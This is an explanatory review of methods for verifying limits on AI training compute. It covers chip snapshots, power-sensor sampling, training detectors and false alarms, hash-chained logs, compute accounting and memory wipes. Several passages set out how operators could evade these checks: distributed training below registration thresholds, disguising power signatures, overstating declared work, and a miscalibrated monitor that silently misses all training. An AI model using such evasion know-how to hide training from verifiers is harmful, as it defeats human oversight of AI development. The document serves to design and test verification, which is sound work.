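Firmware can't easily determine where in memory a program keeps its weights, or whether the chip is training a model at all, since AI chips also run climate simulations and other scientific work. Shavit suggests logging the program along with the memory, so that inspectors can later work out where the weights were. A stricter alternative is to let chips run only programs approved and signed by a server the verifier trusts.

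Ordinary use of a finished model is easier to handle, because the operator can also document the history of the model's weights. Shavit has no complete answer for scientific work, which is one reason he expects exemptions. These would have to be small, because an operator with 12,900 exempt H100s could do a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days with no risk of these inspections detecting it.

### Distributed training

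The formula doesn't depend on where the chips are, so spreading a run over many data centers doesn't help if all the chips are registered. The danger is that distributed training makes it practical to use small groups of chips that the rules leave out. Rahman studies a draft treaty from 2025 that would register only clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. In the training methods he models, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then combine their changes over ordinary internet connections. His simulator estimates the cheapest way to reach each size of run within two years without a registered cluster:

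| Nominal size of run | Unregistered sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent size of an efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column accounts for small sites having to train smaller models for longer than is ideal. The largest run would therefore produce a model about as good as one from an ordinary run a fifth of its nominal size. The estimates for large runs also go well beyond existing experiments. The biggest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with no more than 16 copies of the model. He is confident that such training can exceed the legal thresholds, but much less sure of the figures above 10^26 FLOP.

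The natural fix for Shavit's scheme is to register chips instead of clusters. Scher and Thiergart already favored tracking chips over searching for data centers, partly because of distributed training. If the chips are registered, the inefficiency of distributed training helps the verifier, because a run that needs more computation leaves more snapshots. In Rahman's largest example, the distributed run needs about two and a half times the computation of an ordinary one.

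How complete the registry must be depends on the size of the run. The 10^26 run uses about 75,000 H100s, or 0.4% of the estimated world stock, and the 10^25 run uses 544 chips of similar speed, or one in 37,000. A registry could plausibly be accurate enough to rule out the larger run, but the smaller one could fit within the errors of almost any inventory. Rahman also points out that an operator could combine registered chips with older untracked ones. He rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups but only moderately effective against states.

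He recommends combining it with other measures. Counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by about half. A network of many sites also needs more staff than a single data center, and any of them might report it. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites could help, since finding one site may expose the rest. The New START nuclear treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's facilities up to 18 times a year. But inspections based on suspicion may be harder to arrange. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that countries have never used their right to demand such inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

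### Dangerous models from smaller runs

Inspecting a small sample of chips is enough only if the models that governments worry about come from large runs. Shavit explicitly assumes that they do, and acknowledges that experts disagree. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. So the size of a run is a poor guide to which of two leading models is better. It may still be good enough for setting a threshold, since these rival models also came from large runs. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, a figure Rahman uses, and gives a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4.

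An operator could also stay below the threshold by building on existing models. Ansari's examples include training a finished model further, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, and using more computation when the model answers questions. Transcripts help with further training, because the operator has to show where the starting weights came from, and the rule could count all the training together. They don't help when the operator uses more computation to answer questions, because that involves no training.

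Research is the hardest activity to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. One H100 could do that much computation in 12 days. At 0.1 snapshots a day, there is a 31% chance that the work would leave no snapshot, so even a verifier that inspected every chip could miss it. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales. An operator would have to test its ideas in larger runs to learn which were worth using, and those runs would be easier to detect.

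## How sampling rate and observation time affect detection

Current chips can't securely log the snapshots that Shavit's scheme needs, but a verifier can already measure the electricity that a chip or a building draws. How well these measurements reveal training depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- The sampling rate is the number of new readings per second.
- The averaging time is the stretch of time that each reading summarises.
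- The observed share is the fraction of the time that contributes to any reading at all.

A video camera has the same three properties: frame rate, shutter time and the hours it is switched on. A camera with a high frame rate but a slow shutter takes many blurred pictures, and one that takes sharp pictures but is off at night records nothing that happens then.

### What the sensors inside a GPU measure

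*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested the built-in power sensors of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power during only 25% of the runtime. Readings for the same short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts because the sensor missed much of the chip's activity.

*PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's sensors give about ten new values a second. Combined with the observed share of 25%, this suggests that the sensor measures for about 25 milliseconds and then misses about 75. An operator can't switch jobs in such short gaps, and a minute of training would still produce about 600 readings. The gaps therefore harm detection much less than they would if the sensor ran for six hours a day and was off for eighteen. They do reduce accuracy, since the readings may not represent the time between them.

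Averaging is a separate problem. According to NVIDIA's documentation, as quoted by Yang and colleagues, the standard power reading on recent GPUs is an average over one second, so requesting it more often doesn't improve its time resolution. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes requesting this reading every 50 milliseconds, but treats the results only as a smoothed guide because each value still covers a full second.

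A monitoring program can also receive the same value twice if it reads values faster than the system software publishes them. In *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026) separate three steps that each run at their own rate: the sensor takes a measurement, the system software publishes it, and a program reads the published value. A verifier should ask how often a sensor produces new values, not how often a program can read it.

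A running total of energy avoids some of the blurring, because dividing its increase by the time between two readings gives the average power over only that interval. On the AMD chips that McDaniel and colleagues studied, the energy total updates every millisecond, so they could recover changes that the ordinary power reading smoothed out. But the total includes only what the sensor measured, so a sensor that measured only a quarter of the time would still leave gaps.

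Engineers measuring their own programs can compensate for slow sensors by repeating the work. *Kareus* (2026) describes running each small piece of work repeatedly for five seconds until the energy figure settles, but a verifier can't use this method because it can't ask an operator to repeat undeclared training.

### A training cycle that lasts one second

In large training runs, thousands of chips compute at the same time, exchange results, and then compute again. They draw more power while computing than while exchanging results, so the whole data center's power draw rises and falls with each training step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, based on published descriptions of data centers.

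Averaging can hide this cycle. If each reading averages over exactly one second and a step takes exactly one second, every reading covers one full rise and fall, and they all come out the same. More generally, for a smooth cycle that repeats f times a second, an averaging time of τ seconds leaves this fraction of the swing:

| sin(πfτ) / (πfτ) |

For a cycle of one second, the formula gives:

| Averaging time | Share of the swing that remains |
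|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% |
| 0.25 seconds | 90% |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% |
| 1 second | 0% |

One-second averaging doesn't completely hide steps that take slightly more or less than a second. At 0.9 steps a second, 11% of the swing remains. Taking more readings per second doesn't recover the rest, because each reading is still averaged over one second.

A low sampling rate causes a different error, called aliasing. Suppose a meter takes one instantaneous reading a second while the power rises and falls 0.9 times a second. The power goes through nine tenths of a cycle between readings, so each reading falls a tenth of the way earlier in the cycle than the one before. The readings repeat every ten seconds, and the verifier sees a slow wave of 0.1 cycles a second, although nothing in the data center has that rhythm. To show a cycle at its true frequency, a meter has to take more than two readings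 per cycle.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a detector that looks for the training cycle in a data center's total power. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Under those conditions, it caught at least 90% of training runs that operators were not trying to hide. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second, and to 32% at 20 readings a second when each was averaged over a full second.

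Two readings a second are too few to show the fastest cycles at their true speed, but the detector could still find them at the wrong speed, an effect called aliasing. Many meters prevent aliasing by filtering out fast changes, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to detect the fastest cycles. The electrical equipment between the chips and the meter must also let the cycle through. When it removed at least 90% of the swing near the middle of the range, detection roughly halved.

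### Why one reading a second can be enough

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports an accuracy of 98.2% with one reading a second from nine counters built into NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and the data moving to and from the chip. Training changes many of these at once, over many seconds, so a classifier can recognise it without seeing each step. The minimum of two readings a second applies to a detector that has only total power and looks for the cycle.

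Rahman and Tajdari's data came from 1,404 runs of 162 different workloads on nine types of GPU. Their classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It used 30 seconds of readings at a time, but was still 98.15% accurate with only five seconds, or five readings. After learning from eight of the GPU types, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, although the workloads came from the same collection. They tested no more than eight GPUs at once and did not try other sampling rates. Their results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the counters.

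*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead tested very fast sampling over short periods. A current probe clamped around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 took about 10 million readings a second. The 930 recordings lasted five seconds each and covered 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

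Gargiulo and Kulp then reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, and accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. Almost all of the signal from AI work lies below 20,000 cycles a second, so the extra readings added little. But the reduced rate was still about 38,000 readings a second, and the study doesn't show that a building's electricity meter would work as well. The classifier relied on details within each training step, especially the moment when the chip updates the weights, and a slow meter would blur those details.

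Each training recording contained at least one complete update. For a few models, Gargiulo and Kulp had to shorten the training step to fit it into five seconds. A verifier can't shorten the steps in an operator's run, so its window, the stretch of readings the detector judges at once, has to be long enough for the steps it might encounter.

### Short episodes and continuous recording

A five-second recording can show whether a detector recognises training that is already running, but not whether a verifier would notice training that started and stopped within a day of permitted work. Kimpson tested this with a continuous monitor that measured one H200's electrical current about 200,000 times a second. It caught all 188 episodes of training within declared inference, which lasted from 5 to 240 seconds.

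Every second, the monitor analyzed the previous five-second window of current. It raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five windows. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, close to the minimum this rule allows, because the first and last of three successive windows end two seconds apart. The median covers 141 of the 188 episodes, because an alarm was already on when training began in the other 47.

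A verifier that recorded only part of the time would miss some of these episodes. Suppose that it keeps one five-second window a minute, an observed share of 8%, and needs the whole window to fall within the training. If the operator can't predict the window, the chance of catching an episode that lasts d seconds is

(d − 5) / 60

for episodes between 5 and 65 seconds. An episode of 30 seconds has a 42% chance of being caught, and one of five seconds has none. The same recordings would be ample for a run that trained without a break for a day, since 1,440 windows would fall within it.

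Faster sensors make continuous recording harder. The table compares the four studies, and its last column shows how much data one sensor would produce in a day at two bytes per reading.

| Study | What it measured | Readings per second | Window | Main result | Data per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on each of nine types of GPU | 1 per counter | 30 seconds | 98.2% accuracy | 1.6 megabytes |
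| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data center | 20 | 5 minutes | At least 96% of undisguised runs caught, with 1% false alarms | 3.5 megabytes |
| Kimpson | Current of one H200 | 200,000 | 5 seconds | 188 of 188 episodes caught | 35 gigabytes |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one H200 | 10 million | 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | 1.7 terabytes |

After the 256-fold reduction, Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would produce 6.6 gigabytes a day. The small loss of accuracy is worth accepting because the verifier could record for 256 times as long with the same storage. The verifier could also analyse the readings on the spot and keep only the results, but then nobody could re-examine the original signal with a better detector.

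Disguising training lowered some detection rates in these studies, to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case, but it also generally reduced throughput or made learning less efficient.

### How evidence builds up over a day

A five-minute window gives a detector more to work with than five seconds. The simulated detector cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. In each slice, it measures how strongly the power rises and falls at each speed between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Real training steps speed up and slow down, for example when a chip overheats, so the detector looks for a strong cycle whose speed changes only gradually. It scores each possible path through the slices and keeps the best:

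V = (1/36) × max [ ΣL(k_j, j) − Σ|k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Here k_j is the path's speed in slice j, in steps of 1/16 cycle per second, and L is the logarithm of that cycle's strength relative to a typical one in the same slice. The second sum penalises sudden changes of speed. A burst of random activity might look like training in one slice, but it is unlikely to produce a smooth path through all 36.

When the training steps drifted slightly, the path-following detector still caught every run, while the detection rate of the better of two tests that looked for a fixed speed fell from 98% to 59%.

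In the hardest case that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, up to 73% of five-minute windows escaped detection, so a verifier with only one window would probably miss the run. But in a small test with real training, this evasion required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

It seems natural to multiply the windows together. If each has a 27% chance of catching the training, then 12 windows in an hour would give

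1 − 0.73^12 = 98%

and a full day, with 288 windows, would make escape practically impossible. The simulation gave much lower figures: 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

The windows aren't independent, because each simulated run keeps the same typical step speed and background activity all day. A run that is hard to detect at noon is usually still hard to detect at midnight. The 27% is an average over different runs. The detector flagged some runs in most of their windows, but it flagged 15 of the 200 runs in no more than 2% of theirs, close to the 1% that it flags by mistake when nobody is training.

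Suppose the detector flags 52% of windows in half of all runs and 2% in the other half, for an average of 27%. Each easily detected run would produce about 150 flagged windows a day, and each hard one about six, compared with about three for permitted work. If the verifier wants permitted work to cause an alarm on no more than one day in a thousand, it has to wait for at least ten flagged windows in a day. A hard run reaches ten on only about 7% of days.

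Observing for longer makes these runs easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. Over ten days, a hard run would produce about 58 flagged windows, compared with about 29 for permitted work. A verifier with the same tolerance for false alarms would then catch roughly nine in ten hard runs. If the detector flagged a run no more often than it flagged permitted work, counting flagged windows for longer would never reveal the run.

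Kimpson and colleagues use a test that can raise an alarm at any time, so the verifier doesn't have to choose the length of observation in advance:

1. Compare the window's score with 5,000 windows of simulated permitted work. Let p be the fraction that scored at least as high, counting the new window itself.
2. Convert p into a number, e = 1/(2√p).
3. Multiply the numbers from all the windows so far.
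4. Raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

A window that scores higher than 99% of permitted work has a p-value of 0.01 and multiplies the total by 5, so five such windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm. A window with a median score has a p-value of 0.5 and multiplies the total by 0.71, so ordinary windows lower the total again.

The limit of 1,000 comes from the false-alarm rate. For permitted work, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√p) over that range is exactly 1. The total therefore does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier keeps watching. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 1,000.

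This guarantee assumes that windows of permitted work are independent. In a real data center, some unusual but permitted job might run for weeks and push the total up in every window. The results also depend on a simulation whose model of inference nobody has checked against measurements. Longer observation would not catch all of the 13% of runs that went undetected during the day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the total did not tend to grow, so this test would not catch them even if it ran for months.

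### Too many false alarms

The three false alarms in 2,000 days came from a test that combined many windows. Acting on single windows is much more expensive. There are 17,280 five-second windows in a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% gives

17,280 × 0.01 ≈ 173 alarms per chip per day

With 100,000 chips, that is 17 million a day. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06%, 30-second windows would still give 88 alarms per chip per day.

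Even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms if undeclared training is rare. Suppose that one chip in a thousand is doing undeclared training, and that the detector flags 99% of training windows and 1% of the others. If it checked one window from each of 100,000 chips, it would flag about 99 that are training and 999 that are not, so only about 9% of the alarms would be genuine.

A persistence rule reduces the number by waiting for several flagged windows. Consider the rule that three of the last five must be flagged, applied to separate five-second windows. A false alarm then starts when a flagged window follows two others among the previous four. There are six ways to choose those two, so if false flags are independent, the chance per window is about

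6 × 0.01^3 = 0.000006

This comes to about 0.1 alarms per chip per day instead of 173. A fleet of 100,000 chips would still have about 10,000 alarms a day.

In practice, false flags tend to come in bursts, which weakens the rule. An unusual pattern of customer requests that lasts for a minute can affect 12 windows in a row and easily satisfy the rule. Overlapping windows also weaken it. In Kimpson's monitor, a new five-second window starts every second, so a single odd moment falls within five windows. The overlap helps the monitor catch very short episodes, but it also means that three flagged windows are not independent pieces of evidence.

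Persistence rules can also miss weak signals. A detector that flags training in 99% of windows will almost always flag three out of five, but one that flags only 27% has a 13% chance of doing so, even when the windows are independent. Persistence rules therefore suit detectors that recognise training clearly, while a running total is better when each window adds only a little evidence. The exact rule made little difference for Kimpson's strong signal. Every version from two out of three to five out of five caught all 188 episodes.

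### What one alarm in 8.8 hours shows

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip in a fleet of 100,000 triggered alarms at that rate, there would be about 270,000 a day. The true rate is very uncertain, however, because this estimate rests on a single alarm. If alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours is consistent with anything from one every 350 hours to one every hour and a half, or between about 7,000 and 1.5 million a day across the fleet.

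The chip was also idle for 8.35 of those hours. It ran declared inference for only 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes, with no alarms. Even if the true rate were six alarms an hour, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. An AI company's chips would spend most of their time on inference, serving many models to many customers, and the recordings provide little evidence of how often that would cause an alarm.

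A larger trial could show with 95% confidence that 100,000 chips would produce fewer than ten false alarms a day. It would need about 30,000 chip-days of permitted work without a single alarm, which a verifier could collect by monitoring 1,000 chips for a month. The trial would have to cover the full range of permitted work, because 1,000 chips running the same program would mostly repeat the same test.

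Because large training runs need many chips, a verifier could also ignore an alarm on one chip and investigate only when hundreds show the same pattern at once. However, permitted work can change on hundreds of chips at once too, for instance when an operator starts serving a new model.

A meter for the whole data center measures the chips' combined signal. If N chips train in step, their combined swings grow in proportion to N, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only with the square root of N. With 10,000 chips, the ratio of training signal to unrelated noise is therefore 100 times higher than with one chip. Using one meter also means far fewer detectors that can raise false alarms. With five-minute windows and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag about three windows a day before any further test.

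A building's meter doesn't show which chips caused an alarm, and it detects a rhythm that other work can share with training. Kimpson and colleagues tested classifiers on five simulated non-training loads with a similar rhythm, including periodic inference and a power-control system. The classifiers labeled these loads as training in at least 97% of cases. Longer observation would not correct these errors, because the rhythm lasts as long as the permitted work does.

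### Recording what permitted work looks like

Every false-alarm rate depends on examples of permitted work. A verifier can teach a classifier to separate examples of training from examples of permitted work, as Rahman and Tajdari did. It can also compare new readings only with declared work, as Kimpson's monitor did. This second method requires no examples of disguised training.

Kimpson divided the recordings of declared work, called the reference, into two parts. Kimpson used the first to train the monitor to recognize idle time and two phases of inference: prefill, in which the model reads a prompt, and decode, in which it writes an answer. The second part provided the alarm threshold, a score that 5% of its windows exceeded. With a complete reference, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of training. On the test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle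 ones.

A verifier may quickly notice that something is wrong if the reference leaves out some permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of both parts, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

The opposite failure is more dangerous. When idle time was missing from the first part but present in the second, the idle time looked so unusual that it pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so it looked like a working monitor at an honest site.

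The verifier can expose this with a control test, in which it gives the monitor work known to be training and checks whether an alarm follows. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, and the broken one flagged 0.17%. The verifier can use old recordings, which tests the software, or run real training on the chip, which also tests the probe.

The control has to resemble the training the verifier is worried about. In one experiment, training made up about 5% of the windows used to set the threshold. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so it would have passed a simple control test, but it no longer detected one of the hidden runs at all. A verifier should therefore include controls that are hard to tell apart from permitted work.

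The verifier has to witness the reference recording. If the operator makes it alone, the verifier can't know whether it contains training, and every later judgment depends on that recording. The verifier also needs a way to establish what is running, such as checking the software and data in advance, because the same hardware can run both training and other work. The operator may accept such checks for a few supervised sessions even if it would never allow them all year.

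One recording session isn't enough, because the same work looks slightly different from day to day. A reference taken from about four minutes of decode wrongly flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. The verifier should record over several days, and would presumably have to record again whenever the operator introduced a new model or changed its software. Kimpson used a single small model, so nobody yet knows how many recordings a commercial data center would need.

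A verifier using a classifier built elsewhere still needs local recordings. Kimpson tried two classifiers based on Gargiulo and Kulp's data. One missed a hidden training run completely. The other, which was also trained on examples of disguised training, detected that run but misclassified all of the declared prefill as training. Both had easily distinguished ordinary training from decode, so a verifier that tested them only on those two workloads would not have foreseen either mistake.

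## Continuous records and what they add

A detector can analyze only the readings it receives, so an operator may find it easier to withhold readings than to disguise training. A record is continuous if it accounts for all of every chip's time, including when the chip is idle, switched off or under repair, and if any missing interval triggers an alarm. The alarm requirement is easy to neglect, but a sensor that runs all year gives little protection if nobody investigates ten missing hours.

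### How a tamper-evident log works

With a tamper-evident log, the operator can store the records but can't change them unnoticed. The parts are standard in computer security, and a version for AI chips could work like this:

1. The recording device gives every entry the next number in a sequence.
2. A clock that the operator can't adjust supplies the start and end of the interval that the entry covers. Each interval begins when the previous one ended.
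3. The device includes the hash of the previous entry. Anyone who altered an old entry would therefore have to alter every later one too. This is a hash chain.
4. The device signs the entry with a key that the operator can't read.
5. It sends the new hash to a machine outside the operator's control, which returns a signed receipt with its own time.

The hash of entry i is

h_i = H(i, start_i, end_i, data_i, h_(i−1))

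Suppose that a chip writes one entry an hour. The hashes below are shortened to two characters:

| Entry | Interval | Work | Previous hash | Own hash | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 09:00–10:00 | Inference | 3a | 7c | 10:00 |
| 42 | 10:00–11:00 | Training | 7c | e9 | 11:00 |
| 43 | 11:00–12:00 | Inference | e9 | 15 | 12:00 |

If the operator deletes entry 42, the numbers jump from 41 to 43, an hour is missing, and entry 43 refers to a hash that no remaining entry has. An operator that had stolen the signing key could change "training" to "inference" and recompute everything that follows to make a consistent chain. But the altered entry's hash would differ from e9, for which the outside machine issued a receipt at 11:00. Receipts also stop the operator from cutting off the end of the log, which would leave no jump in the numbers.

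Suppose the operator disconnects the device at 10:00 and submits entry 42 at 16:00. The entry is meant to cover the hour before 11:00, but its receipt is five hours late. A broken cable could cause the same delay, so the delay doesn't prove a violation. The verifier should still treat the hour as missing until it has other evidence, because the operator had five hours in which to falsify the entry. In a data center with no outside connection, a sealed machine inside the building could issue the receipts, and inspectors could read it during visits.

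### A complete log can be false

A hash chain protects whatever the device recorded, including mistakes and lies. If the operator labels the work "inference" and the device merely signs that label, the log can cover every second of the year and still be wrong. A log can also omit a hundred hours even if every entry in it is true.

A verifier can test completeness by adding up the intervals. To test whether the entries are true, it needs evidence that the operator didn't supply, such as a copy of the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes making this copy with passive splitters, which divide the light in the optical fibers, so the copying needs no processor that both sides trust. A privacy-preserving facility then checks the operator's data against recorded hashes. Hashes can't reveal messages hidden in the timing of the data or in the headers of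 network packets, so the design adds a gateway device to remove those messages.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting uses a log to limit how much work an operator could have hidden. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the operator keeps a registry of what a data center's chips did. The verifier tests the registry by re-running random parts of the declared work on a cluster that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

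For example, suppose that an operator has 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours:

| | Operator's declaration | Verifier's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted jobs | 6.12 million | 5.40 million |
| Idle time | 0.72 million | 0.72 million |
| Repairs | 0.36 million | 0 |
| Total | 7.20 million | 6.12 million |

The declaration accounts for every chip-hour. Power readings confirm the idle time, but the re-runs suggest that the jobs needed only 5.4 million chip-hours, and the verifier has no evidence of the repairs. That leaves 1.08 million chip-hours unverified, or 15% of the total, equivalent to 1,500 chips for the whole month. At full speed, those chips could perform about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that month, so a hidden run could reach 10^25 FLOP within three months. Two thirds of this capacity comes from overstated work. If the verifier couldn't confirm the idle time either, the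 unverified share would rise to 25%.

Re-running exposes invented jobs and exaggerated jobs in different ways. An invented job usually fails because its results don't reproduce. If 300 randomly chosen chip-hours all reproduce correctly, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the declared chip-hours were invented, after repeating only 0.005% of the work. An exaggerated job produces the right results but took less time than the operator claimed, so to catch it the verifier must also measure how long the work takes.

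The expected time depends on how efficiently the operator used its chips. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed. One of their options is to assume that all declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed efficiency)

If a verifier assumes that H100s run at 50% efficiency, it will expect a job of 10^24 operations to take about 556,000 chip-hours. An honest operator that achieved only 35% would use about 794,000 and couldn't explain the other 238,000. If the verifier instead assumed 35%, an operator that secretly reached 50% could hide another job 43% as large as the declared one. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that good engineers achieve, and helping honest operators reach it.

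An operator could also overstate work by declaring the same job twice or by padding a program with calculations that it never performs. Baker and colleagues consider padding especially hard to detect. They also discuss matching each chip's physical signals to its declared job. Kimpson, whose current monitor does this, argues that it is harder to evade than a search for training because the signals must look like one particular job. The monitor would fail if the operator could run the job in less time while keeping the same signals.

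As with Shavit's transcripts, the operator might forge the history of a declared training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud make this harder by having the developer commit to a random seed in advance. But an operator might still join records from different runs, leaving an error only where they meet. Re-running randomly chosen segments would probably miss that error, so Baker and colleagues recommend also running tests that take little compute on every segment.

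*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that verifying only a model's total training FLOP, or only the split between training and inference, will not be enough. In the example above, a remainder of 1% would still allow about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP a month, which could matter if small runs are dangerous.

### How far a power meter limits hidden work

A verifier can't work out the exact number of operations from an electricity meter, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies and its clock speed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much work could be hidden within this uncertainty, assuming that the meter is perfect and the declared work really ran.

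A chip's power is

P = rF + P_0

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P_0 is overhead such as idle power and cooling. Over a whole period, the chip performs C_d declared operations and C_h hidden ones, and uses

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0

The verifier sees only E. It has to accept any total that honest work could explain, up to the highest plausible cost per operation and the highest overhead. A cheating operator would therefore run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low, and spend the saved energy on hidden work. It can hide at most

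C_h = [(r_max − r_min) × C_d + (E_0,max − E_0,min)] / r_h

The hidden work must also fit in the time the declared work leaves free. If the declared work fills a share x of the chip's capacity C_max, the hidden work can't exceed γ(1 − x) × C_max, where γ is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs. The bound, β, is the smaller of the two limits divided by C_max, at the x that lets the operator hide the most work.

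On NVIDIA A100s, declared 16-bit work cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and the cheapest hidden 8-bit work cost 0.51. The overhead varied by 41.2 watts. The two limits meet when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, and because 8-bit work runs twice as fast,

β = 2 × (1 − 0.42) = 1.16

The meter therefore can't rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of all those the chip could have done in the declared format. This upper limit assumes that the operator can reach every favorable extreme at once. In a test, Kimpson and his co-authors hid 41% without using more energy than an honest run.

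More information lowers the bound. The last column below gives an illustrative calculation of how long 10,000 chips would take to hide 10^25 operations if each chip reached the bound. The paper does not extend its result to many chips.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Time to hide 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.1 months |
| Also its energy cost, from re-running it | 0.34 | 3.6 months |
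| Also that hidden work costs at least as much as two tested AI workloads | 0.071 | 17 months |
| Also that the chip was never cold and unused | 0.059 | 21 months |

The bound drops to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the declared work ran, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for determining it. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's hardware behaves almost exactly like the operator's. If the chips differ more, the bound could be 0.54.

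The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator is hiding, which the verifier can't check with the meter. A milder assumption is that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers, although many developers now use 8-bit ones. Assuming 16-bit training lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-running.

All these values come from one GPU model, whose clock couldn't be controlled in the experiments. The values are also based only on total energy, whereas the detectors that recognised training used the pattern of power over time. A power meter may therefore be much more useful for identifying the kind of work running than for counting operations.

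### Filling or erasing the memory

A different approach is to leave the operator too little memory to train. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* describes a simple version for a chip that should be idle. The verifier sends enough random data to fill 99% of the chip's memory, and asks for it back at the end of the idle period. If the operator returns all of it, any other work could have used only about 1% of the memory. This could confirm the idle time in a compute account.

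In a more practical version, the verifier sends a short seed, from which the chip slowly computes the data. The verifier then keeps asking questions that the chip can answer quickly only if it has stored the result. The author aims to at most double an honest operator's time or memory, apart from a fixed startup overhead, but calls the protocol "very brittle" and thinks the note may contain major errors. Nobody has shown that the protocol works on an H100, where an operator might move data to a disk. Extending it to permitted work currently relies on cryptography with an enormous overhead.

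Monfared and colleagues also keep a block of data in the GPU's memory, but challenge the GPU at random times, because constant challenges would use too much power and computation. The GPU may continue other work during a challenge.

Memory wipes remove hidden data that is already stored. The chip overwrites its memory with values computed from a seed, and the verifier asks for values from random locations. The reply deadline is too short for the chip to recompute a value it hasn't stored. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports a test on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, that overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes. Extrapolating from measurements on H200 hardware, the post estimates that wiping one tray of GB200s, a more recent NVIDIA system, would take 43 minutes without its disks. With 15 terabytes of disks, the wipe could take more than 24 hours. All parts of a system must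 be full at the same time, or the operator could move hidden data from one part to another.

These times are far from the target in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, whose author proposes three measures, any one of which would probably make hidden training impractical with current algorithms:

- Account for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory.
- Wipe the memory every few minutes.
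- Re-run enough output to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic available for hidden messages. Current prototypes leave about 1%.

The author spent about a week on the question and knew of no prototype that met these thresholds, though a later note gives a more optimistic view of how quickly one could be developed.

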